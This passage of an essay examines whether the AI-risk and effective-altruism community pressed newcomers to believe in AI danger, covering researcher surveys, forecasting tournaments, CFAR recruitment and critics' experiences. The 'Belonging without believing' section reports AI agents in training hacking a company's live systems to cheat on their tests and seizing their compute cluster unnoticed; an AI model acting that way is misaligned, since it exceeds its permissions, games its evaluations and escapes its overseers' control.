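McLean's interviewees all worried about AI to some extent. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, by contrast, Trötzmüller (2022) advertised in EA groups on Reddit, Slack and Facebook for people who thought the concern was overblown. He asked them whether general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside people using it as a weapon, and whether EA overrated AI safety as a cause. He interviewed the 22 who answered no to the first question or yes to the second.

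Between them, they doubted all five premises. Some thought machine learning lacked an essential ingredient of intelligence, and that improving what it could already do brought nobody closer to finding it. One believed an AI would have no drive to grow, because it had never had to survive. Others expected AIs to learn human morality from their training material. Several couldn't see how a program without a body could beat a civilisation, and some thought people would notice and switch it off.

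A quarter of the interviewees worked with AI professionally, and another fifth did so as a small part of their jobs. But 60% had spent 50 hours or less on AI safety in their lives, including conversations. Denise Melchin, commenting on the forum, suggested that anyone looking for *good* objections should have picked people with more exposure to the arguments. Later developments have also weakened some of the objections. One person was sure that if you asked a computer when human-level AI would arrive, it could only repeat an expert's answer from the internet. Another asked for examples of AI that had already gone wrong, and by 2026 there were many.

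Some doubts were about the community. One interviewee worried that the belief in AI risk could be traced to a few thinkers whom EAs respect, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that people outside EA didn't seem to arrive at it independently. Another thought that people who had spent years on the problem, and gained status from it, would find it hard to admit that it wasn't so serious. Both suspicions are plausible enough to test, though neither interviewee offered evidence beyond their own impressions.

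Trötzmüller warned that his sample was biased and should not stand for EA as a whole. He had hoped to count how many people gave each answer, but gave up because interviewees kept mixing the two questions together. Quite a few were worried about AI and simply didn't want it to get more money. The interviews don't measure how common sceptics are in EA, but they do show that in 2022 sceptics were easy to find there and could say what they doubted. Trötzmüller already believed in a substantial risk, and the interviews barely changed his view. Forum readers gave the post a score of 293, so they didn't mind reading about these doubts. It may have helped that he shared their concern about AI and presented the arguments partly as material for communicating AI safety better.

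### AI researchers at large

The usual source for a baseline outside the community is a series of surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, whose organisation has roots in the AI-risk community, led all four.

In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers answered at least part of the survey. For one version of a question about extinction risk, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

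In the published version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. The median answer was 10% for the version about humans failing to control advanced AI, twice the median for the more general version. But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents gave a rough impression rather than a considered estimate.

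The 2024 round came out in 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that Grace and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at big AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment, so the median was at least 10%. The survey also found that 72% wanted AI safety research given higher priority.

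The apparent doubling of concern in a year, from 5% in 2023, could be partly or wholly an effect of the question's wording, because 51% of respondents to one wording in 2023 had already answered 10% or more. The result does support the narrower claim Alexander cites it for, that researchers who don't work for AI companies are worried too.

Critics doubt that these figures measure anything. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes the objection that asking researchers for a probability of extinction encourages them to think of AI as an existential threat, and one participant in the 2023 round regretted taking part. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted that year responded, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may instead over-represent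 people who are optimistic about the field. It also points out that researchers' median dates for full automation differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about jobs or about what machines could do.

With the general public, the format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, while those who gave it as "1 in X" had a median of about 1 in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the public, but the difference between 5% and 10% still doesn't support strong conclusions.

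Survey answers also depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a slightly altered version of Grace's question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The survey's organisers attributed the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also to the altered wording, the answer bands, and two years of AI progress.

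A November 2026 survey asked AI researchers about policy instead. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers can hold that view without having a high p(doom).

Taken at face value, the typical estimate is 5–10% among AI researchers and 25% among summit guests. The gap is real, but both groups include people who think the danger is slight by their group's standards and people who expect the worst. If the community has an axiom, it may be that the risk is at least a few per cent, but it isn't that AI will kill everyone. Many outsiders with no stake in the matter would agree that the risk is at least a few per cent.

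### Do opponents persuade each other?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether people's beliefs about such risks were open to argument. It recruited 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests, and 80 experts on AI and other global dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, read other teams' reasoning and revised their numbers. The institute offered prizes for good forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

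They hardly converged. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Individual answers varied far more. Excluding a few people who said exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The participants may not have engaged closely enough with the other side. In the spring of 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, in a project it called an adversarial collaboration. Eleven were experts worried about AI and eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's best arguments, met to discuss them, and tried to work out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10%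 to 0.12%.

The worried experts cut their estimate by a fifth and the superforecasters raised theirs by a fifth, though the experts' change was much larger in percentage points. Anyone who takes this as proof that the worried experts were dogmatic has to conclude the same about the superforecasters.

Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, so neither disputed premise 1. They differed over what would follow. The sceptics thought extinction was such an extraordinary event that only very strong evidence could make it probable, and they expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond. The concerned thought the historical record was a poor guide to a world with a new kind of agent more capable than humans. Their estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and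 the concerned 40%, that AI would cause severe harm to humanity in the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

The participants also looked for a question whose answer would be known by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This barely meets the test of saying in advance what would change one's mind, because the researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of a twenty-point gap.

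The superforecasters have since turned out to have underestimated AI progress, though these results don't test their forecasts of extinction. When the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and again found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, admits to underestimating progress too.

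This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI. But the sceptics in the collaboration had already accepted that very capable AI would arrive, and the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy so far and how likely they thought extinction was. Faster progress also doesn't seem to have alarmed superforecasters as a group, since their median estimate for AI doom by 2100 was 0.15% in a small pilot study that METR published in August 2025.

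### Belonging without believing

Few people in these experiments changed their minds because of arguments, but several people changed theirs because of an accident in the summer of 2026. Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents, while still in training, hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, to steal information that would help them cheat on their tests. Nobody at OpenAI knew at the time. One group of agents took full control of the computing cluster it was running on.

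Soon afterwards an employee of an AI safety organisation posted *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* on the EA Forum. The writer had read LessWrong for years, found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, and gone to work in the field, but "deep down" had never thought extinction or a serious loss of control plausible in the next few years. While helping to make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writer began to find the book silly, especially the idea that an AI would break out of a laboratory during a test. After the incident the writer came to expect a serious loss of control unless society responds, but still thought it more likely than not that something would change that course.

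This is one person's account, so it can't show how many colleagues felt the same, though a commenter recognised the conflict between reason and feeling. Still, the writer worked in AI safety for some time while privately scoffing at the field's best-known book, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody gets into the community without accepting its creed. It is unclear from the post whether they could have expressed that view at work.

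The reasoning behind the change of mind is also weaker than it might look. The incident is real evidence for premise 2 and for the instrumental behaviour Bostrom predicted, because the agents pursued a goal by means nobody had approved, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could overpower humanity. The writer admits that their opinions are based largely on "vibes" and that they held the old view partly because it was emotionally tolerable, and a frightening event can either correct that sort of bias or replace it with another.

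Better-informed people also revised their views that summer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The EA Forum post casts some doubt on every figure in these surveys. Before the incident, its writer would have told a pollster 5–15%, close to Hinton's estimate, and would have looked like a moderately worried member. But the number came from what the writer calls an emotional impression, and the writer's actual belief was closer to "this won't happen". Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People may also raise or lower their answers towards what their friends would think sensible. The surveys also miss people who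 left because they had stopped believing or were tired of arguing.

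## Were newcomers pressed to accept the danger?

A group can gain sincere believers by giving people good reasons or by wearing them down until they agree. One way to tell pressure from ordinary persuasion is to ask whether the method would work equally well for a false belief. Evidence usually favours true beliefs, but tiredness, distance from home and the wish to keep new friends can lead people to accept false beliefs as easily as true ones.

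Most persuasion mixes argument with social influence. A physics summer school takes teenagers away from home and surrounds them with enthusiasts, and people don't generally think worse of physics for it. But the teachers are open about what they teach, and a student who stays unconvinced loses very little. Several former recruits say the AI-risk community was less open about its aims, or made it harder to stay unconvinced.

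### Nuño Sempere and the summer camp

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, published *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* on 23 January 2023 to explain why he distrusted very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. Some of his reasons were about the arguments. For example, he suspected that far more effort goes into finding arguments for doom than against it. Other reasons came from his own experience. He had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that CFAR organised until 2019, and had absorbed the outlook of the circle around CFAR, MIRI and LessWrong between 2016 and 2019.

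He writes that some people in that circle would go to great lengths to convince others that AI mattered. Isolation troubled him most. He says that taking people out of their normal lives for days or weeks makes them more pliable and more open to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are right, and he was "a bit freaked out" by how far ESPR had taken this. He doesn't describe any particular session or conversation at the camp, so readers can't judge how bad it was.

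Sempere gives a more specific example, involving an argument about how to estimate the risk from AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, had split the case into steps and multiplied their probabilities, which tends to produce a lower figure. Nate Soares of MIRI replied in a blog post that this method is biased, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Sempere thought it sensible to give both views some weight. Someone who gets 10% from Carlsmith's method and 80% from Soares's, and trusts them equally, should say 45%. But he felt social pressure to drop the lower estimate, as though that post had settled the matter.

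He also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He suspected that the movement's leaders there treat short timelines and high risk as the rational view, which gives newcomers a social reason to be persuaded. That could be true, but people who are already half convinced are also more likely to move, and those who do move meet researchers who know the subject well. We can't tell from his observation which of these explains the change.

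Sempere limits his own claims. He says he was largely arguing with what he used to believe, that perhaps nobody holds that view any more, and that his experience may not generalise. After an instructor at the ESPR camp contacted him, he added that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to fix the problems he described. He thought CFAR had gone badly wrong but that organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which he knew less well, had not. He still put the chance of doom at around 10%, so he had little reason to make people who worried about AI look foolish. His estimate also remained lower than theirs, despite whatever pressure they put on him.

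The longest reply came from a member of MIRI's communications staff, who agreed with part of the complaint. This commenter thought Soares's argument against Carlsmith's was good but "debunked" was much too strong a word, and congratulated Sempere on resisting anyone who said otherwise. The commenter conceded that there is some social distortion in the Bay Area, but thought the wider culture distorts more in the opposite direction. The idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction, so people may need time and company before they can weigh it fairly. Another reader answered that the community's distortions might be concentrated on AI, in which case being more reasonable than outsiders in general would not help much.

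### What CFAR wanted from its workshops

The most damaging testimony in Sempere's post is a Facebook comment by a co-founder of CFAR who had since left and whom Sempere does not name. Someone had asked the co-founder what CFAR's real purpose was, if it wasn't to make people think better.

The co-founder answered that CFAR had "always fetishized the end of the world". According to the co-founder, staff wanted to wow people with the workshops, but also to lure them into being scared of AI in a particular way and possibly recruit them to projects like MIRI's, an aim that was usually consciously hidden. The co-founder said staff decided what participants needed to hear while knowing hardly anything about their lives, and organised the workshops to suppress any inclination to notice this and object. Staff periodically asked whether the workshops were worth running at all, but the question never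 affected what CFAR did.

This is first-hand evidence about intentions, which a participant could easily have missed. But it comes from one angry person looking back on a project they had come to reject, so it needs support from other accounts.

Some of that support comes from Anna Salamon, who was often in charge of CFAR between 2012 and 2020. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she writes that she was scared about AI all the time in those years. She paid most attention to participants who might do good work on AI safety, donate, or spread the culture. A large majority of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways. She also says she sometimes responded to public criticism by withholding information about how CFAR worked, to make its plans harder to criticise.

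Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, went further in a comment under *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), the post that announced its return. He said he had seen first-hand that some staff put agendas, often unstated, ahead of participants' interests. He didn't describe the agendas in detail, and he thought at least 95% of participants had no problem. Salamon disputed this, saying that when she hoped to recruit a particular participant, she generally told them. She said her mistakes were in how the group formed its opinions, not in basic honesty towards individuals.

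Other people did not see this. The MIRI staff member had attended workshops in 2013 and 2018 and found neither dishonest, though they thought the co-founder's story sounded like a realistic way for things to go wrong. Someone else who had worked with CFAR wrote that its workshops took a risk by using an intense atmosphere to open people's minds, but did so only to teach methods of thinking. This person had never heard staff discuss applying those methods to AI safety.

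These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Staff can recruit for a cause without lecturing on it, by choosing whom to befriend and invite back, and most participants would not notice. Salamon's account supports the co-founder's claims that recruitment was a motive and that staff gave some participants more attention than others. The claim that staff consciously hid this aim from participants has weaker support, because Salamon denies it and Sabien's account is not specific.

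It also applies better to some years than to others. In December 2016 CFAR announced its aim publicly, in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. Even the co-founder calls this a move towards honesty, though an incomplete one. In a comment on Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon proposed the slogan "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" for the new focus and admitted that she hadn't worked out how to explain it clearly. The co-founder called the phrase gibberish. The MIRI staff member took it to mean that CFAR should teach good reasoning on principle, with no exceptions for convenience, because good reasoning would help with the danger.

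Some supporters saw a problem at once, in 2016. One donor planned to stop giving, arguing that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported the worry. Another reader feared stronger pressure to accept the community's consensus on AI without thinking it through. An organisation does not resolve either objection by being open about its purpose.

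CFAR's May 2019 newsletter invited computer scientists to workshops and told them they needed no previous experience with AI risk. According to a former colleague of Salamon's, the workshops' website said that they recruited for MIRI. But about a quarter of the programme was Circling, an exercise in which group members talk about what they are feeling at that moment. Staff had deep personal conversations with participants, then met and decided fairly quickly whom to select. The former colleague thought that staff handled this tension well and knew of nobody they had mistreated. Still, someone who has just confided in a recruiter will probably find it harder to tell them that the organisation's main premise is wrong.

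CFAR resumed its main workshops in November 2025, the first since 2022. Salamon thinks these avoid the old problem, and reports that a fellow instructor liked the participants for the first time "instead of feeling at war".

### University groups

Students have described similar pressure at universities. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, from August 2023, is a first-hand account by Dave, who had just resigned as president of the EA group at Columbia University. He had joined through its introductory course. Three months later the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference, followed by a retreat for people who build longtermist groups. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew he shouldn't change his mind too quickly, but he went home believing it.

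He thinks retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system". For five days, guests hear confident claims about subjects they don't know, with no time to look up the objections. They are in an unfamiliar place, where disagreeing with the organisers makes them stand out. Agreement among the other guests is also weaker evidence than if twenty people had reached the same conclusion separately, because Dave was at a retreat for longtermists, who were there partly because they already held such views.

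He decided that he had been duped after several months and a second reading of critical posts such as *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. During those months, people in EA rewarded him socially for saying he cared about AI safety. Once he stopped, he had to explain himself, while those who agreed with the consensus did not.

Dave also says that, as an organiser, he asked five participants at the end of one introductory course to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He spent his time urging the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. If organisers do this every term, the people who stay will mostly be those who accepted the danger, without anyone having to argue with the others or exclude them, and the next newcomers will meet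 a group that seems unanimous.

Readers raised fair objections, including that two people out of five is hardly groupthink. Dave thought it suspicious that neither of the two had a background in AI, but one commenter replied that nobody expects students who worry about the climate to have a degree in climate science. Others had the opposite experience in the Bay Area, where senior members pressed them to justify their concern about AI and answer counterarguments. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of the problems Dave described. That group ran no introductory course, paid nobody, and helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. The organiser suggested that the title should have referred only to Columbia.

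A student who had helped to restart a group at another university reported an almost identical experience to Dave's, and had left because the others would not engage with criticism of AI safety. The student felt sure that lying about caring most about AI would bring in funding, but hadn't tried it. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, wrote that he too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his views was that they might have been very different in another social setting. He added that core researchers are often much less certain than the general mood suggests. He also wrote that a local group can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

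MacAskill's comment is the strongest corroboration, because he helped to found the movement and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. It also suggests that recruiters can exert this kind of pressure without being dishonest. Organisers who believe the world may end soon will naturally see a new AI safety researcher as more of a success than a thoughtful sceptic.

Money could strengthen the effect. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year to organise a group full-time, and part-time organisers received a share of that. Most worked 15 hours a week or less. Dave called his own pay outrageous. One commenter suggested that organisers who expect better funding for promoting AI safety might gradually come to believe in it, to avoid the discomfort of saying something they don't think. That is plausible, but nobody in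 the discussion showed that the funder had turned down a group for its opinions.

The head of university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run a retreat that Dave attended, apologised to him and said he was not alone. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about large questions, but urged participants to keep other communities they can return to. She also said that one of the most common reasons her team declined to support a group was that its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments around them. So the centre was trying to screen out the problem Dave describes, and often found it.

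Popular retreats turn people away, so an organiser could test a retreat's own effect by comparing guests with applicants who narrowly missed a place. A year later, the organiser would ask both groups for their estimate of the risk and the best objection to it. If the guests were more worried but no better at stating objections, that would suggest pressure, but if they could also state the objections well, they had probably learned something. Dave's belief faded after he went home and read the critics, which fits his theory but would also happen if the critics were right.

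### Careers advice

80,000 Hours reaches many people that student groups don't. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one reader said that on uncharitable days the site felt like a recruitment platform for careers in AI and longtermism, but that around 2015 it had seemed like a broader guide. The reader wanted it to be more open about this change because many of its users are impressionable students.

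Another commenter complained about the quality of the arguments. An adviser at 80,000 Hours had offered Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a reason to worry much more about AI. The thesis allows for hostile goals but doesn't show that they are likely, so an adviser who uses it that way is presenting a possibility as a forecast.

The same person had reviewed a draft careers article with the claim that many experts "now" thought existing methods could lead to transformative AI. The reviewer asked for evidence that the number was growing. A senior figure at Anthropic wanted to keep the line to avoid losing an important point "to measurability bias", and it stayed in without a source. The article's author replied that he had relied on surveys and conversations with many experts, and that he should probably have added a footnote. He also pointed out that the reviewer had thought the claim was probably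 right. Careless sourcing isn't pressure, but a student who read the article as neutral advice wouldn't know that the reviewer had questioned the claim.

An adviser who also managed others described working quite differently. This adviser tries to explain the reasons for each claim and how confident they are in it, encourages people to think problems through for themselves, and tries to stop them from deferring when they shouldn't. Both descriptions may be accurate, but of different advisers.

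### A sceptic whom nobody pushed

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's experience in Finland, which she wrote about in 2022, fits less well with the idea that recruiters pressed newcomers to accept the danger. She had a master's degree in computer science, worked as a data scientist, and helped organise EA Finland. When members of her local group first mentioned the danger, in about 2018 and 2019, she thought they misunderstood how machine learning worked. She told a meeting that she preferred to worry about people misusing AI, and as far as she remembers nobody objected.

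As she grew fonder of the movement, its concern with AI began to make her anxious, so she found ways to avoid forming an opinion. At first she told herself she hadn't read enough. Later she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway, and then that engineered diseases were a more likely threat, until she noticed that she only believed in the dangers she knew nothing about. She even wondered whether "AI" meant one thing at her office and another in EA.

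Eventually she read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and took a course on AI safety, but she still had no settled view. She realised she was afraid of concluding that the risk didn't matter, and so didn't really want to make up her mind. She also didn't want to tell people she didn't believe in it.

By her own account, she had little contact with professional AI safety researchers, so her story is not evidence about MIRI or the Bay Area. It also doesn't show that anyone treated her badly. But she knew more about machine learning than most of the people around her, and for years the group didn't benefit from her doubts, because she liked the group and was afraid of where the doubts might lead. Rules against manipulation would not have helped her, but it might have helped if an experienced member had asked what she thought and had clearly been content with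 either answer.

### Did the movement hide its interest in AI?

In a 2023 paper for the University of Antwerp, the researcher Mollie Gleiberman made the broader accusation that EA had, from the beginning, presented itself to the public and new recruits as a movement about global poverty, while its core members cared about AI and the other concerns now called longtermism. Her evidence comes from the movement's own record, not from personal experience of being recruited. If she is right, many people joined one project and were then pressed to support another.

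The usual objection is that EA discussed AI risk openly, and plenty of evidence supports this. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The introductory course at Columbia covered poverty and animals first, but then spent whole weeks on existential risk, longtermism and AI. Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as hidden in plain sight, so she concedes that a curious recruit could have found it.

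Gleiberman has a better case about emphasis. The MIRI staff member who replied to Sempere recalled that Open Philanthropy went out of its way to discuss milder dangers in its earliest write-ups on AI risk, and said that MIRI had probably understated its fears in the past too. The commenter thought people in EA around 2010 had a social incentive to avoid the subject, because talk of a machine takeover sounded crackpot and didn't help end malaria. This account supports Gleiberman's observation that the public message was milder than the private belief, but it suggests the motive was embarrassment rather than a plan to deceive.

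A toned-down message can mislead newcomers, whatever the motive. Hyvärinen heard about AI risk soon after she joined EA, from members who discussed it openly, but for some time she did not know how many of the movement's leading figures took it seriously. She writes that if she had known, she might have hastily concluded that the movement was not for her.

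## What did it cost to publish doubts?

A newcomer who keeps quiet about a doubt risks very little. If people who publish their doubts lose jobs, grants or friends for holding the wrong opinion, that is evidence that a community keeps doubters out. Harsh replies aren't, because anyone who publishes an argument has to expect them. Several critics say they suffered such losses or feared they would, and the best-documented case began with a paper from December 2021.

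### Cremer and Kemp's paper

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked in the field they criticised, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call the study of global catastrophes vital but object that the field grew up around one set of moral ideas, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines longtermism with transhumanism, the hope that people will develop into something better than human, and total utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, including by bringing more happy people into existence.

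These ideas affect how the field defines the danger. Bostrom counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put the two in the same category. They accept that an unpopular moral view can be correct, but think it risky for a field that advises on everyone's future to rely on a single moral view.

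The paper does not deny any of the five extinction premises. It was more radical than the field on one point, criticising the best-known texts for treating attempts to stop a dangerous technology as hopeless or undesirable. MIRI now campaigns for such a halt. Cremer and Kemp's experience is therefore evidence of what happens to people who criticise the field's leaders, methods and funders. It is much weaker evidence of what happens to people who argue that AI won't kill anyone.

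They described their experience in an EA Forum post, also titled *Democratising Risk*. The published paper was version 28. It had more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they would probably disagree. They write that they lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish and whether funders would punish them or their institutions. According to the post, senior scholars warned them privately that criticising EA's central figures could cut off money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, some of the same people tried to stop them from publishing, and others accused them of bad intentions. Many members of EA thanked them in private, and some asked them to keep that support secret.

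This is first-hand testimony, but Cremer and Kemp withheld the scholars' names to protect their privacy, so nobody can ask the scholars for their version. They also said that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified, and that many EAs had read drafts generously and improved them. Cremer later wrote, in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), that disagreeing with some of EA's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting".

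### What funders and readers replied

Several funders replied under the post. MacAskill said he was pained by what had happened and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism. One grant-maker promised not to hold the paper against the authors or their institutions in any of his decisions. Someone replying on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the pair did not speak for the organization. The head of EA Funds was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas.

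Public promises carry some weight because a funder who broke one would look bad, but rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason. A commenter who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years and was about to join Open Philanthropy offered better evidence. Cremer's institute had regularly received grants from Open Philanthropy. Kemp's centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so there was no grant to withdraw. The commenter had also spent a lot of time looking for a case in which a major funder punished a critic, and had never found one.

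Cremer largely agreed. She had seen no convincing evidence that Open Philanthropy would retaliate, and her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. But some people with influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs believed it would, and they acted on that belief. This is a milder and more plausible accusation than blacklisting, because senior colleagues who fear retaliation can talk junior ones out of publishing even when the funder sincerely tolerates criticism.

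An author may be warned against publishing even if few colleagues fear the funders. Suppose 5% of the reviewers in a field would advise against publication for that reason. If 20 reviewers picked at random read a paper, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give that advice. Such a warning is therefore weak evidence of a general climate of fear. It could still sway the author, though, because it may come from a mentor or from the person who renews their contract.

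Other readers thought the paper deserved its poor reviews. A commenter called Rubi found it badly argued because it took on too much, stated objections without defending them, and left out obvious replies. For example, it questioned "differential technological development", the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, without giving the case for it. Cremer answered that nobody held orthodox papers to this standard, and that the field had adopted the same policy with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. She added that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had read a draft, had told them to concentrate on one section but also to compare the approach with its alternatives, and that it was hard to do both.

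Rubi's complaint about breadth is fair. The paper covers moral philosophy, definitions, risk assessment and democratic reform, and several of these could have filled their own paper. Cremer's answer is also relevant, because a high standard protects a belief if only its critics have to meet it. But one example that she chose herself can't establish that only critics had to meet the standard here.

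Rubi also argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of a wrong argument if people would do harm by believing it. Rubi later explained that this meant not paying to promote consistently bad work, and that nobody should lose funding over Cremer and Kemp's paper. Another commenter was uneasy that some replies had come close to a stronger version of the idea, and said that if it was common in the community, Cremer and Kemp's account would be more believable. The idea is particularly dangerous in this field because a grant-maker who thinks everyone may die can regard almost any mistaken reassurance as harmful.

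Some of the discussion was unpleasant. One commenter told a long parable about a charity that hires a researcher who turns out to be a "wild activist", and asked whether it matched the authors' case. Another reader called this attempted character assassination. An anonymous supporter of the paper hinted that Rubi might be Ó hÉigeartaigh under another name, which both denied. The supporter said they stayed anonymous because open disagreement would probably destroy any chance of a job or a grant in EA.

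A similar argument took place in 2017, when Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said that criticism should face a high burden of proof because false but memorable criticism had destroyed organisations. In *response to criticism* (2017), a critic who had portrayed Todd as hostile to criticism in general partly retracted that, noting that Todd objected to adversarial criticism and that 80,000 Hours kept a public page of its own mistakes. Todd's worry is reasonable, but if only critics face the high burden, weak praise will spread more easily than weak criticism, and readers will get too favourable an impression even if nobody lies to them.

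### Jessica Taylor on short timelines

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, posted "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong. She argued that people in and around AI have incentives to say that human-level AI is near, whether or not it is, because such forecasts attract money and attention. She also noted that when AI researchers on Twitter objected to Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, their objections mostly didn't imply that human-level AI was close. Some of the replies suggested that experts already knew deep learning couldn't reason. If so, Taylor thought, this was a reason to doubt the short timelines that technology executives and rationalists believed in.

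Scott Alexander first objected that "scam" suggests deliberate fraud, when Taylor was mostly describing people who honestly report biased reasoning. He also thought that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards *long* timelines, or in favour of either American political party, so readers should not change their minds because of this one. Many of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits and had no product to sell. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

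Taylor replied that courts hear both sides even though a lawyer can argue for anything, because some cases turn out stronger than others. She didn't think she could have written an equally good essay about the opposite bias without lying. Another commenter did describe an opposite bias, saying that established AI researchers saw long timelines as the respectable view because they remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed. Someone else pointed out that nonprofits have incentives too, since universities and think tanks sell advice, and a dangerous new technology increases demand for it.

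The most useful part of the exchange was about secrecy. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, asked readers to imagine that Alice won't discuss biological weapons in public for fear of helping terrorists. If someone posts an essay saying such weapons are too difficult to build, Alice can't correct it without explaining how to build them. A person who thinks they can see a quick route to powerful AI has the same problem. Their silence may be responsible, but it leaves sceptics arguing against reasons they can't examine, and other members may assume the hidden reasons are good. As a partial solution, one reader proposed publishing the forecast and saying how much of it depends on private information.

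Later events counted against Taylor's conclusion. Six years later, a commenter who had been sceptical of the AI boom in the same discussion wrote that "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI. The incentives may still have existed, since people can be rewarded for saying something true. The exchange shows only mild consequences for dissent. On the believers' own website, Taylor had called a widely held belief a scam and received detailed arguments in return.

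### "Doing EA Better"

About ten members of EA published a long critique called "Doing EA Better" in January 2023, under a joint pseudonym. One part, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, distinguishes shallow criticism, which suggests technical adjustments in the movement's own language, from deep criticism, which attacks prominent people or their ideas, or says that a great deal has to change. "Doing EA Better" argues that EA was admirably open to shallow criticism but remarkably resistant to deep criticism.

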